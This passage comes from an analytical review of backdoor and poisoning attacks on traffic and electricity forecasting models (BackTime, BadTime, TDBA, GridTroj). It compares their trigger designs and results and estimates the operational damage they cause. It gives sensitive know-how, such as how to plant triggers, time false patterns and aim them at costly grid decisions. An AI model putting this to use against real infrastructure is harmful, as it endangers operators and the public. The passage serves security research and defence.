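| Starts from real data, then adjusted | 0.312 ± 0.026 | 0.437 ± 0.003 |
| Real data, never adjusted | 0.502 ± 0.009 | 0.431 ± 0.002 |
| Random, never adjusted | 0.525 ± 0.018 | 0.504 ± 0.007 |

Adjusting the trigger accounts for most of the reduction in attack error. Starting from real data instead of random values lowers that error by only 0.023, though it avoids a large rise in clean error. Xiang and colleagues did not adjust a trigger that started from random values, so the benefit of starting from real data might disappear once the trigger is adjusted.

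A random trigger in BadTime's training procedure does far better than BackTime's optimised trigger, which has an attack error of 0.750 on the same data and model. The random trigger's high clean error suggests that some of the target pattern may appear in forecasts without the trigger, which would make its attack error misleadingly low, but the gap is wide. BadTime's lead over BackTime must therefore come more from how the attacker poisons the data and trains the model than from the quality of the trigger.

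Xiang and colleagues report that the attack still works with a shorter trigger, whose total length is 10% of the input window, or about nine false values split between two variables. Adjusting the trigger accounts for most of the extra training time. With TimesNet, an epoch of the attack takes 1.76 times as long as a clean epoch on ETTh1 and 2.82 times as long on Electricity.

### Results at 96 steps

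The main experiments cover seven datasets and six models, all with 96 steps of input and 96 of forecast. Four of the datasets come from electricity transformers. The others record electricity use, weather and the exchange rates of eight currencies. The table gives the attack error averaged over the six models:

| Dataset | Clean training | BackTime | BadTime | BadTime's reduction from clean training |
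|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.820 | 0.717 | 0.360 | 56% |
| ETTh2 | 0.817 | 0.756 | 0.373 | 54% |
| ETTm1 | 0.802 | 0.750 | 0.334 | 58% |
| ETTm2 | 0.517 | 0.542 | 0.253 | 51% |
| Electricity | 0.767 | 0.745 | 0.258 | 66% |
| Weather | 0.801 | 0.693 | 0.240 | 70% |
| Exchange | 0.549 | 0.508 | 0.196 | 64% |
| All | 0.725 | 0.673 | 0.288 | 60% |

BadTime has the lowest attack error in all 42 combinations of dataset and model. It works best on iTransformer, where its attack error averages 0.189, and worst on Autoformer, where the average is 0.400, still 46% below that model's error after clean training.

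On average, the attack has little effect on ordinary forecasts, raising clean error by 0.7% and the error on non-target variables by 0.9%. TSMixer pulls the clean-error average down because its clean error falls by 5% after poisoning, while Mamba's rises by 4%. The effect can be larger in individual cases. iTransformer's clean error on Electricity rises by over 15%, from 0.245 to 0.283, which a careful customer with its own benchmark might notice.

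BackTime hardly works in these experiments. Its average attack error is 7% below that of clean training, and almost all of the improvement comes from TSMixer and TimeMixer. On the other four models, it does no better than clean training or only slightly better. On ETTm1, BackTime reduces the attack error by 6% on average, compared with 45% in Lin and colleagues' own tests. On TimesNet and Autoformer, the two models both studies used, its error on ETTm1 is now higher than that of clean training.

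The longer forecast may explain BadTime's 57% lead over BackTime, but several other things changed too. BackTime reuses BadTime's single target variable, so the graph in its trigger generator has one node and no similar variables to learn from. The patterns also seem to be much larger than BackTime's budget of 0.4 standard deviations would allow. If BackTime's settings were not retuned for each dataset and model as BadTime's were, that would widen the gap. Even a well-tuned BackTime would lack BadTime's separate losses and access to the real model, so the lead is only weak evidence that BadTime's design is better at the same level of access.

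### From 96 to 720 steps

Xiang and colleagues tested longer forecasts on ETTh1 with TimesNet. They kept the pattern's hump shape and stretched it to fit each horizon. The attack errors come from single runs:

| Forecast length | Clean training | BackTime | BadTime | BadTime's reduction from clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 steps (4 days) | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 | 57% |
| 192 steps (8 days) | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 | 45% |
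| 336 steps (14 days) | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 | 48% |
| 720 steps (30 days) | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 | 47% |

BadTime's error rises by half between the shortest forecast and the longest, but three quarters of that increase occurs between 96 and 192 steps. From 192 steps to the longest forecast, the length nearly quadruples and the error grows by only 9%. If the attack's influence faded steadily over hundreds of steps, the error would probably rise more evenly.

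These figures mix two things, because BadTime's attack error covers the target variable's whole forecast. The pattern fills about 55% of it, and the rest counts as correct when it matches the true future. A rough calculation can separate them. At 96 steps, the clean model's error is 0.424 over all seven variables and 0.432 over the six that the attacker did not target, so its error on the target variable must be about 0.376. If the part of the forecast after the pattern has that error too, the error on the pattern itself follows by subtraction. Repeating this at each length gives:

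| Forecast length | Clean training, pattern only | BackTime, pattern only | BadTime, pattern only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | 1.12 | 1.07 | 0.30 |
| 192 steps | 1.23 | 1.08 | 0.53 |
| 336 steps | 1.33 | 1.11 | 0.53 |
| 720 steps | 1.42 | 1.23 | 0.59 |

The later part of a forecast is usually harder to predict, so the true errors on the pattern are probably somewhat lower than these estimates. By this measure, BadTime removes about 73% of the distance to the pattern at 96 steps, compared with the published 57%. Its error on the pattern nearly doubles by 720 steps, a sharper loss of accuracy than the published figures suggest, but it still removes almost 60% of the distance.

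An average error over the whole pattern also can't show where the forecast departs from it. The model might match the first week of the false hump closely and lose it later, as expected from the fading argument, or be slightly off throughout. Errors for each forecast step would show which happens.

Using a hump as the target pattern makes long forecasts easier to steer, because a hump that lasts 16 days is as simple a shape as one that lasts two, and the model can produce it by stretching a single curve. At 96 steps, attack errors were slightly higher for an upward trend (0.375) and an up-and-down pattern (0.378) than for the hump, but both are also simple shapes. Nobody has shown that a short trigger can make a model predict hundreds of steps of an irregular pattern, such as a false load curve with a different peak each day.

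Xiang and colleagues describe BadTime as extending the attackable horizon from 12 to 720 steps. Twelve steps is the only length Lin and colleagues tested with BackTime, not a limit they found, and 720 is the longest setting in the standard benchmark. BackTime's poor results at 96 steps suggest that it does have a limit, but they don't show where it is, because the number of target variables changed along with the forecast length. Running both attacks on the same target variables at 12, 24, 48 and 96 steps would show how much of the difficulty comes from the horizon. BadTime's false pattern lasts for nearly 400 of the 720 steps, always starting with the first, and the attacker leaves the rest of the forecast alone.

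## How the attacker sets when the pattern appears

BackTime and BadTime both start the target pattern at the first step of the forecast. BackTime also starts it at the same moment in every target variable. TDBA, which Liu and colleagues published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, removes both restrictions. The attacker gives each target variable its own delay and can choose new delays each time they use the trigger.

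Liu and colleagues motivate this with an evening rush hour scenario. An attacker inserts the trigger at about 18:00. The forecast places false congestion 30 minutes after the trigger on the side roads drivers would use as detours, one hour after it on the main highway, and 2.5 hours after it near metro stations. The trigger must therefore carry information about timing as well as activate the backdoor.

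### A separate delay for each variable

The attacker writes the trigger into the series just as in BackTime. For target variable $s$, the pattern $p$ then starts $\Delta_s$ steps after the trigger ends:

$$X[t+\Delta_s : t+\Delta_s+t_{PTN},\;s]\;\leftarrow\; p[:,s]$$

In the experiments, the forecast has 12 steps and the pattern has seven, so the whole pattern fits inside the forecast only with a delay of 0 to 5 steps. With a delay of 0, the pattern immediately follows the trigger, as in BackTime. With a delay of 3, three true readings follow the trigger, then seven false ones, then true readings again.

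The gap between trigger and pattern may also help a false forecast last through updates, though Liu and colleagues don't discuss this. In BackTime's training data, only one window per injection resembles a live attack, with the whole trigger in the input and the whole pattern still to come. With a delay of 5, TDBA's training data has six such windows per injection. The model therefore learns to keep forecasting the pattern as true readings arrive, and the false forecast could last through five updates. Liu and colleagues score each test window separately, so their results don't show whether it does.

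### How the trigger encodes the delay

The trigger generator needs to know the delay it should encode. TDBA supplies this through a guidance matrix $A_d$ with one column per target variable. Each column is a bell curve centred on the chosen delay:

$$A_d[d,s]=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-\Delta_s)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\qquad d=0,\dots,5$$

$Z$ makes the column add up to 1, and $\sigma$ sets the width of the curve, which is 1 in all the experiments. For a delay of 3, the exponentials are 0.011, 0.135, 0.607, 1, 0.607 and 0.135, which add up to 2.495. Dividing by that total gives the middle row below:

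| Delay | Position 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 |

Liu and colleagues describe the smoothed curve as a differentiable signal about position, but training never has to adjust the delays because the attacker sets them beforehand. A plain marker, with a 1 at the chosen position and 0 elsewhere, would distinguish the six delays just as well. Smoothing probably makes the generator start with similar triggers for neighbouring delays, which could speed up learning. Neither ablation tests a plain marker.

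Liu and colleagues built two generators that use the matrix. The graph-based one, TDBA-GCN, adds a term to BackTime's generator:

$$\hat g = A\,X_{bef}^{\top}\,W + A\,A_d^{\top}\,W_d$$

The first term computes a trigger from recent readings, as before. The second term uses the learned matrix $W_d$ to turn each guidance column into a four-step adjustment to that trigger.

The graph $A$ also blends the second term across variables. Each road's trigger combines the road's own delay, with a weight of 1, and the delays of all other target roads, weighted by their similarity. On PEMS03, there are about 106 other target roads, many with much the same daily cycle. If their delays differ, together they could outweigh the road's own delay. Training might avoid this by pushing the similarities towards zero, but the graph would then contribute little.

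The other generator, TDBA-Inv, works backwards from a future containing the pattern. It also receives time markers and the guidance matrix, but the matrix only repeats the pattern's position, which is already in the main input.

### Weighting the training windows

While tuning the generator, the attacker weights each training window with an extended version of BackTime's soft identification:

$$\beta(t)=\mathbb{1}\big(c^{TGR}_t=t_{TGR}\big)\cdot\eta\!\left(\frac{P[t,\Delta]}{t_{PTN}}\right)\cdot e^{-\lambda\Delta}$$

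The first two factors come from BackTime, and $P[t,\Delta]$ is the number of pattern steps still in the future. The third factor is new. Liu and colleagues use it to give later patterns less weight, so that patterns near the start of the forecast are favoured, which seems at odds with the purpose of the attack.

The third factor could, however, offset the extra weight that the first two give to late patterns. With no delay, the first two factors add up to 4 over the windows around one injection. With a delay of 5, they add up to 8.1 because the pattern stays in the future longer. Late patterns would therefore count about twice as much as immediate ones without a penalty, and a $\lambda$ of about 0.14 would make the two totals roughly equal. The formula uses a single delay $\Delta$ per window, but Liu and colleagues don't explain how to combine the delays of different variables.

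The full loss has two error terms and a size penalty:

$$L_G=\sum_{t}\Big[\beta(t)\,L_{tp}(t)+\lambda_{cln}L_{cln}(t)\Big]+\lambda_{reg}\|g\|_2^2$$

$L_{tp}$ is the mean squared error on the positions where the pattern belongs, and $L_{cln}$ is the same error on the rest of the forecast. BackTime's generator has no separate term like $L_{cln}$. The last term penalises large triggers and replaces BackTime's requirement that the trigger's values roughly cancel out.

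### Results with random delays

Liu and colleagues tested TDBA on five datasets, with the same surrogate and victim models as in the BackTime study. They kept BackTime's injection rates but picked the attacked variables at random for each injection, so the model had to learn the trigger for every variable. In the test set, each attacked variable had its own random delay. The table gives the attack error for the cone-shaped pattern, averaged over the three victims:

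| Dataset | Random | Manhattan | BackTime | TDBA-Inv | TDBA-GCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 13.42 | 7.39 | 23.22 | 3.48 | 3.68 |
| PEMS03 | 23.26 | 18.61 | 22.04 | 19.72 | 17.21 |
| PEMS04 | 32.04 | 38.54 | 30.75 | 27.40 | 27.85 |
| PEMS08 | 27.33 | 32.58 | 25.10 | 17.79 | 17.52 |
| ETTh1 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 2.74 | 2.22 | 2.90 |

On every dataset, one of the two TDBA variants has the lowest error, but it isn't always the same one. TDBA-GCN has higher error than BackTime on ETTh1, where the graph has only about two nodes. TDBA-Inv has higher error than Manhattan on PEMS03, both on average and with each of the three victim models.

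Two of the figures for TDBA-GCN look wrong. Its attack errors on PEMS03 were 18.63 with TimesNet, 17.06 with FEDformer and 16.94 with Autoformer, which average 17.54, not the published 17.21. The corrected average cuts its lead over Manhattan from 8% to 6%, and the lead is only 1% with FEDformer. On PEMS08, the published clean error (18.32) and side error (18.46) are identical to those on PEMS03, and the attack error (17.52) is nearly equal to the corrected PEMS03 average. Part of the PEMS08 entry may therefore be a copy of the PEMS03 results. This problem doesn't affect TDBA-Inv's large lead over the baselines on PEMS08.

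For other pattern shapes, Liu and colleagues report results only for Autoformer on PEMS03. For an upward trend, TDBA-GCN had an attack error of 17.70, almost the same as Manhattan's 17.73, while TDBA-Inv's 23.33 was much worse than BackTime's 20.04. For the up-and-down pattern, the attack error was 15.50 for TDBA-GCN and 15.73 for random triggers. The 15.73 is probably a mistake, because swapping it with the side error printed next to it, 25.53, would bring both in line with the other results for random triggers.

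### BackTime under shifted patterns

The comparison with BackTime is less informative than it appears in the table. Liu and colleagues trained fixed-delay versions of BackTime, each with the same delay in every variable, but tested them all on the random delays. If the six delays are equally likely, the learned delay matches the test delay for only one attacked variable in six on average. BackTime's higher error therefore comes largely from being tested on a task it was not designed for.

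The victim trains on one poisoned dataset, so an attacker using BackTime must commit to one delay before training. TDBA's flexibility is useful in practice because it lets the attacker decide later. An attacker who knows the delay in advance could instead use the matching version of BackTime. Testing each BackTime version on its own delay would show whether TDBA's flexibility reduces accuracy.

A useful baseline would be a set of six random triggers, one for each delay. Liu and colleagues' Random attack uses the same trigger for every delay, so the trigger can't indicate where the model should put the pattern. Six distinct triggers could indicate this, and comparing them with TDBA would separate the benefit of encoding the delay from the benefit of a trained generator.

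The results on Weather are hard to reconcile with the original BackTime study, where BackTime was the best attack on this dataset and Manhattan the worst. Here the order is reversed, with Manhattan at 7.39 and BackTime at 23.22. The mismatch in delays could explain BackTime's poor result but not the 90% drop in Manhattan's error, since an unpredictable delay should make the task harder for both attacks. Something else must differ between the two studies, perhaps the height of the pattern or how the attacker writes it into the series.

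TDBA also affects the rest of the forecast more than a comparison with BackTime alone would suggest. On PEMS03, the side error was 17.51 with TDBA-Inv, 18.46 with TDBA-GCN and 18.49 with BackTime, but only 14.73 with Manhattan, although all four had similar clean errors. On Weather with TimesNet, TDBA-Inv's clean error was 26.91, about twice TDBA-GCN's 12.93, so an operator might notice a problem even without a trigger.

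### Whether the pattern arrives on time

Attack error mixes up the pattern's timing with its shape. Take a hypothetical pattern that raises a forecast by 0, 10, 20, 30, 20, 10 and 0 vehicles over seven steps, in otherwise steady traffic. The errors of four imperfect forecasts would be:

| Forecast | Attack error |
|---|---|
| No pattern at all | 12.9 |
| Right shape, one step late | 8.6 |
| Right shape, two steps late | 12.9 |
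| Constant increase of 10 vehicles | 8.6 |

A correctly shaped jam that arrives one step late scores the same as a constant increase with no timing information. This may help explain why Manhattan comes so close to TDBA on PEMS03 even though its triggers are not designed to encode a delay.

The most direct evidence that TDBA controls the timing is a plotted example from PEMS04 with Autoformer. Four sensors have different delays, and the false pattern appears at the chosen position in each sensor's forecast. To measure this across the test set, researchers could find where the pattern best fits each forecast and count how often that position matches the chosen delay. They could also report the attack error separately for each delay, since the weighting deliberately favours early patterns.

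The ablations remove either the guidance matrix or the position-aware loss. Their full-model figures match those for Autoformer on PEMS03:

| Version | TDBA-Inv, attack error | TDBA-Inv, side error | TDBA-GCN, attack error | TDBA-GCN, side error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 18.25 | 16.25 | 16.94 | 17.40 |
| No guidance matrix | 35.34 | 18.84 | 30.64 | 26.44 |
| No position-aware loss | 29.48 | 19.82 | 28.99 | 21.44 |

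Removing the matrix raises the attack error by 94% for TDBA-Inv and 81% for TDBA-GCN. Liu and colleagues attribute the increase to lost positional information, but that can't be the whole explanation. Random triggers reached 25.79 on the same data and model while using one trigger for every delay, so a generator without the matrix should be able to do at least as well. TDBA-Inv still has the pattern in its input, so it doesn't lose the information, yet its error rises more than TDBA-GCN's. Removing the matrix may have disrupted the generator's training in some other way.

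Without the position-aware loss, both variants again do worse than random triggers. This ablation replaces the whole attack loss with an ordinary MAE, which removes the window weights, the delay penalty and the separate term for the rest of the forecast together, so the result can't show which of them matters.

### Delays of minutes and delays of hours

The traffic readings come every five minutes, as Wang (2024) confirms in *PeMS03 and PeMS04*, so the longest delay in the PEMS experiments is 25 minutes. All three delays in the rush-hour story are longer:

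| Road in the story | Delay after the trigger | Steps | Shortest forecast that fits the whole pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side roads | 30 minutes | 6 | 13 steps |
| Main highway | 1 hour | 12 | 19 steps |
| Roads near metro stations | 2.5 hours | 30 | 37 steps |

The side roads miss the limit by only one step, but a pattern 2.5 hours away needs a forecast three times as long as any that Liu and colleagues tested. It would also need a longer input window, because with 12 steps of input, the whole trigger stays in the window for only 40 minutes after the attack. Later forecasts would probably return to normal long before the false congestion was due, so operators would have time to reverse any decision based on the false forecast.

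Liu and colleagues' other examples, a stock price that rises days later and a delayed peak in electricity load, could also need longer forecasts. Xiang and colleagues say that TDBA reaches 12 steps ahead. BadTime works on far longer forecasts but can't delay its pattern, so no published attack lets the attacker choose when the pattern starts in a long forecast. Such an attack would have to encode more delays. A 52-step pattern can start at 45 different points in a 96-step forecast, compared with six in TDBA's tests.

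Xiang and colleagues also cite a test-time attack that steers a forecast's timing, direction and amplitude. So an attacker may be able to delay a false pattern without planting a backdoor.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that TDBA supports only one target pattern per training run, so the attacker can choose when a false jam appears but must decide its shape before the victim trains the model. They also say that TDBA transfers poorly across domains, and they hope to fix this with triggers that adapt to new kinds of data.

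## What a steered forecast does to traffic and power decisions

BackTime, BadTime and TDBA all measure success by how closely the forecast matches the attacker's pattern. But a false forecast causes harm only if it changes a decision made by a person or an automatic system, and nobody corrects that decision in time. An attack can therefore match its pattern very closely and still cause no harm.

### From forecast to decision

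Let $y$ be what really happens, $\hat y$ the forecast, and $C(a,y)$ the cost of taking action $a$ when $y$ happens. An operator who trusts the forecast takes the action $a(\hat y)$ that would be cheapest if the forecast were right. The harm is the difference from the action they would have taken with perfect knowledge:

$$\text{extra cost}=C(a(\hat y),\,y)-C(a(y),\,y)$$

In a hypothetical grid that can supply 100 MW, the operator decides each evening whether to spend €5,000 to start an extra power station for the next day's peak hour. If the station is off, the operator has to buy power for any demand above 100 MW at €3,000 per megawatt.

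| True peak | Forecast | Forecast error | Decision | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 MW | 95 MW | 25 MW | Leave the station off | €0 |
| 97 MW | 102 MW | 5 MW | Start the station | €5,000 |
| 104 MW | 99 MW | 5 MW | Leave the station off | €7,000 |

The largest error does no harm because 70 MW and 95 MW lead to the same decision, but the two smaller errors cause harm because they move the forecast across the 100 MW limit. An attacker with a backdoor can exploit this by waiting to use the trigger until a day when demand is close to the limit.

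The extra cost also depends on when the operator discovers the error. If a correct forecast arrives while there is still time to start the station, the error in the last row adds no cost.

### A larger error that costs less

*Does Demand Response Increase Vulnerability to Cyber Attacks by Adversarial Data Modifications?* (Kortmann and Cramer, 2026) found a similar effect in a simulated factory. The factory uses a forecast of the next day's hourly electricity prices in Germany to move production to the cheapest hours, but it must use the same total electricity each day. Kortmann and Cramer ran two test-time attacks on the forecasting model. One pushed the forecast as far as possible from its original values. The other, the mirror attack, pushed it towards the day's price curve flipped around its average, so that expensive hours looked cheap.

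The first attack changed the forecast two to three times as much as the mirror attack but cost the factory less. Without an attack, the most flexible version of the factory saved 8.3% of its electricity costs by shifting production. The mirror attack at its strongest eliminated that saving, while the first attack at the same strength left the factory clearly better off than with constant production.

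The reason is that the first attack tended to raise or lower the whole price curve. Suppose it adds the same amount $c$ to every hourly price $P_t$, and the factory buys $p_t$ units of electricity in hour $t$. The cost that the factory expects becomes

$$\sum_t (P_t+c)\,p_t=\sum_t P_t\,p_t+c\sum_t p_t$$

The last term is the same for every schedule because the daily total is fixed, so the cheapest schedule does not change, however large $c$ is. The mirror attack changes which hours look cheap, so the factory buys at the wrong times.

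Kortmann and Cramer judged that a person might overlook changes of up to about 0.1 standard deviations in the model's inputs. When the changes stayed within that limit, the factory kept about 90% of the financial benefit of flexible production. A backdoor may do more damage with changes this small, because poisoned training can teach a model to respond to a small trigger with a large change in its forecast.

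### A backdoor that aims at operating cost

GridTroj, the attack in *Mind the Intention*, uses a target pattern chosen for the harm it would do. It is aimed at distribution networks, the local part of the grid that delivers power to homes and businesses and takes in power from sources such as solar panels. Network operators use forecasts to plan a day ahead.

A BackTime attacker picks a shape, such as a cone, and then looks for a trigger that makes the model forecast it. A GridTroj attacker first looks for a shape that would disrupt the operator's plan. Starting from a real stretch of past data, $Y_d$, the attacker looks for the small change $\delta$ that does the most damage:

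$$\max_{\delta}\; J_{op}(Y_d+\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$$

$J_{op}$ is the quantity the operator tries to minimise, and $\varepsilon$ keeps the pattern close to something that really happened. Further constraints rule out physically impossible values. The attacker also uses $J_{op}$ to choose when the pattern appears, which variables to poison and which training windows to alter. The trigger generator's loss still rewards a close match to the target, but an extra term penalises the misses that would most reduce the damage.

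The formula leaves out the true outcome, which affects the harm. A forecast of no sun would make the operator's plan look expensive, but the actual cost might be small if the day turned out sunny. The experiments probably use a better measure than the formula suggests, because overestimates did more damage in them, even though overestimating solar power would make the plan look cheaper.

### What gets worse in the simulated networks

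The experiments use four standard test networks with 13 to 123 buses (connection points) and a public dataset of renewable-energy scenarios at 15-minute intervals. The main forecasting model is PatchTST, which predicts the next 96 steps, or one day. An optimiser plans the day from the forecast, and the simulation then applies the plan to the true values. There are three planning tasks:

- Voltage control adjusts transformers and other equipment to reduce power losses and keep voltages within 5% of their nominal level.
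- Economic dispatch schedules batteries and purchases from the main grid at the lowest cost.
- The combined task covers both and also schedules electric-vehicle charging.

The table gives averages over the four networks. Extra cost is relative to the best plan with perfect knowledge, and the violation rate is the percentage of voltages outside the limits.

| Task | Measure | Clean training | BackTime | BadTime | GridTroj |
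|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage control | Extra cost | 11.0% | 46.2% | 59.9% | 87.3% |
| | Violation rate | 0.124% | 0.428% | 0.584% | 0.795% |
| Economic dispatch | Extra cost | 1.3% | 13.3% | 15.0% | 18.5% |
| | Violation rate | 0.066% | 0.154% | 0.176% | 0.278% |
| Combined | Extra cost | 3.1% | 17.2% | 19.9% | 27.8% |
| | Violation rate | 0.142% | 0.295% | 0.403% | 0.483% |

The extra cost GridTroj causes is 39% higher than BackTime's in economic dispatch, 62% higher in the combined task and 89% higher in voltage control. In voltage control, "cost" means power losses plus a penalty for voltages outside the limits, so the 87.3% figure is not an increase in anyone's bill. Violations remain rare, at under 1% on average, although GridTroj makes them about six times as common in voltage control.

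A preset false shape in a forecast can evidently do considerable damage when an optimiser plans a whole day around it. In *Mind the Intention*, the preset-shape attack BackTime raises the extra cost of economic dispatch from 1.3% to 13.3%, which is 70% of the increase that GridTroj achieves. This result doesn't support the paper's argument that such attacks often fail to disrupt operations meaningfully.

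The results support the paper's main claim, that the size of a forecast error is a poor guide to the damage it does. GridTroj did more damage than the other attack, although both seem to have changed the forecasts by similar amounts. Dividing the extra cost by the paper's figure for damage per unit of change in the forecast gives a change of between 0.16 and 0.18 on the paper's scale for both attacks in all three tasks.

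Most of that advantage comes from planning the target. Without the planning stage, GridTroj's extra cost falls to 17.7% in the combined task and 13.6% in economic dispatch, almost the same as BackTime's. The pattern's timing matters most, so always starting it at the first step of the forecast, as BackTime and BadTime do, may miss the hours when an error would be most expensive.

Poisoning three of the dataset's seven variables instead of one raised the extra cost in the combined task from 22.4% to 27.8%, and poisoning a fourth did not raise it further. PatchTST normally forecasts each variable separately, so the increase probably comes from giving the operator several false forecasts at once.

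### Which decisions go wrong

In a case study of the combined task on the 33-bus network, an attack makes the forecast overestimate solar power. The transformer and capacitor settings don't change, so the error is harmless for those decisions. But the batteries don't store enough energy beforehand, and the operator has to buy power when it is most expensive. Many electric vehicles charge more slowly in the evening or have their charging interrupted.

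The severity of the attack depends on whether the operator can limit charging at any moment. If so, the attack only adds costs and inconveniences drivers. Otherwise, evening charging overloads the network, and the optimiser finds no plan that satisfies all the constraints. That is a warning sign, but the study did not simulate a blackout or the emergency measures an operator would take to prevent one.

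The simulation also fixes the charging plan and all on-or-off and step settings a day ahead, which limits how much the operator can correct. An operator who updated the forecast at noon could revise some of these decisions, but the experiments don't measure how much of the damage would remain.

### How far the results go

The study compares GridTroj with a test-time attack that also aims to raise operating costs. The main experiments on BackTime, BadTime and TDBA include no such comparison. The test-time attack raised costs in the combined task by 14.0%, about half as much as GridTroj did. But it ran on an LSTM, an older recurrent network, while GridTroj ran on PatchTST, so the difference may come partly from the forecasting models. A fair test would run both attacks on the same model.

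It is also unclear how much access GridTroj needs. *Mind the Intention* says the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or training details, but its procedure trains the forecasting model and trigger generator in turn, with a separate attack loss and extra weight on the hardest poisoned examples. The results therefore seem to apply to an attacker who trains the model, as in BadTime, and may overstate what an attacker can achieve by poisoning data alone.

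On ordinary inputs, the backdoored model forecasts nearly as well as a clean one. Its MAE on the 33-bus network is 0.172, compared with 0.163 after clean training. But the paper does not report how much these forecasts cost the operator. Its own argument implies that a small rise in forecast error could come with a larger rise in cost, which an operator might notice before the attacker used the trigger.

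Agah, Li and Mohammadi (2025), in *Impact of Data Poisoning Attacks on Feasibility and Optimality*, also judge poisoning by its effect on decisions. They study models that replace the optimiser, and measure whether the resulting plan respects the grid's limits and how close it comes to the best plan. Poisoned training data can distort such a model's plan even if the forecast is correct.

### Load forecasts and shared training

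Some decisions that depend on a load forecast are hard to reverse. After a blackout, operators reconnect customers in stages, and they need to know how much power each group will draw. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) describes a test-time attack on these forecasts. If the forecast is too low, the operator may reconnect more load than the network can carry. The operator discovers the error only after reconnecting the customers, and the restoration can fail.

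Other work on load forecasting studies data poisoning without a trigger. In *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025), the attacker raises or lowers a random share of past load values by some percentage. A model trained on inflated values tends to overestimate demand, which can lead to large economic losses.

An attacker may also be able to poison a model through shared training. In federated learning, each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the model's parameters to a server, which averages them. The server never sees the data, so it can't inspect the data for false readings. Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, tested this with 20 Australian households in groups of two. One household in each group altered its own training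 data between 10:30 and 12:30, and Sievers and colleagues measured the effect on the other household's forecasts in those hours:

| Forecast | Rise in error, random changes | Rise in error, changes from a trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Solar generation | 18% | 48% |
| Household load | 14% | 9% |
| Load minus solar generation | 24% | 26% |

Sievers and colleagues call this a backdoor, but it differs from BackTime. The trigger is the time of day, so the attacker doesn't need access to anyone's live readings, and the attacker makes the forecast worse without choosing its shape. A daily trigger is also easier to find, because a household that checked its forecast errors hour by hour would see them rise around noon.

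Each group has two households, so the attacker controls half of the average. Sievers and colleagues chose this size as a stress test, and the effect would probably be smaller in a large group. They warn that poor forecasts could lead to badly timed battery charging, but they measure only forecast error. A 48% rise in error could cost a household a lot of money or none, depending on how its battery controller uses the forecast and how quickly it responds to actual sunshine.

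Federated load forecasting can also span whole regions. *A Robust and Heterogeneity-Aware Federated Learning Framework with Knowledge Distillation* (Zuo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a system and lists security vulnerabilities among the weaknesses of existing ones. A compromised region could act as the malicious household does. None of these studies plants a chosen target pattern in a model that several utilities train together, so it is unknown whether the pattern would survive the averaging.

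### Traffic signals and Project Green Light

Lin and colleagues motivate BackTime with the example of traffic lights. They write that several countries use traffic forecasting systems to control signal timing, citing Google's Project Green Light. They argue that hackers could cause widespread congestion by manipulating the inputs.

According to Google Research, *Green Light* uses driving trends from Google Maps to model typical traffic at a junction and suggest changes to its signal timing. The city's engineers review each suggestion and, if they accept it, make the change with the city's own tools. Google doesn't mention forecasts of the next hour's traffic in its description.

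Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former Chief of Streets, writes in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that the system isn't directly connected to the city's signal controls and that most of its suggestions are minor, such as moving a few seconds from one phase to another. Since 2024, Boston has applied suggestions at more than a quarter of its 900 signalised junctions. It reversed the changes at about a third of those junctions because traffic had not improved or had got worse.

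BackTime's 35-minute false traffic jam would therefore have little effect on Green Light. The jam would probably be over before an engineer looked at the suggestion, and it would falsify road sensor readings, while Green Light uses movement data from phones. To change a suggestion, an attacker would have to distort the typical traffic pattern at a junction, probably for much longer.

Human review is only a partial defence. Boston's engineers check whether the system has identified the signal phases correctly and whether a change would make pedestrians wait too long. Neither check would reveal false traffic data. The later report on whether a change worked also uses Google's data, so an attacker who could keep falsifying that data might hide the harm. A bad change might not look suspicious either, because a Google study of timing changes in ten cities found that many of the changes increased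 delays without any attack.

A controller that automatically retimes traffic signals using a short-term forecast would better illustrate the danger. Lin and colleagues don't test one, and neither does the TDBA study, whose rush-hour scenario also assumes that false congestion would change what drivers or operators do. Liu and colleagues likewise measure only forecast error in their 2022 traffic attack. Researchers could feed triggered forecasts to a signal controller in a traffic simulator, then measure the added delay and how quickly the controller recovers once real readings contradict the forecast.

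### Real incidents

No attacker is known to have used a backdoor in a forecasting model against a working traffic or power system. The evidence for BackTime, BadTime, TDBA and GridTroj comes from stored datasets and simulations.

The closest real events are cyberattacks on organisations that produce or use forecasts. *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* mentions the coordinated attacks on three Ukrainian power companies in 2015 and an attack on a major US load-forecasting provider in 2018. It cites them as reasons to worry about power system reliability, not as examples of poisoned models. The 2018 attack shows that forecasting providers are targets, and a provider that trains models for many utilities would be a good place to plant a backdoor.

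The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no such attack has happened. Forecasts are often wrong for ordinary reasons, so an operator who sees one bad forecast among many good ones has little reason to suspect the training data.

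## Whether detectors notice the poisoned data or the trigger

Even without a particular reason to suspect the training data, an operator can run an automatic check on it or on the live readings that reach the model. Lin and colleagues argue that human judgment is an unreliable test of stealth, because spotting an odd stretch of a time series often takes specialist knowledge. They use anomaly detectors instead, reasoning that a conspicuous trigger would differ enough from the original data for a detector to flag it. The BadTime and TDBA studies also test stealth with anomaly detectors.

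None of the three studies tested human reviewers, so nobody knows how well a traffic engineer would do. An engineer could check things a general detector can't, such as whether the vehicles counted at one sensor turn up at the next.

### How the detectors work

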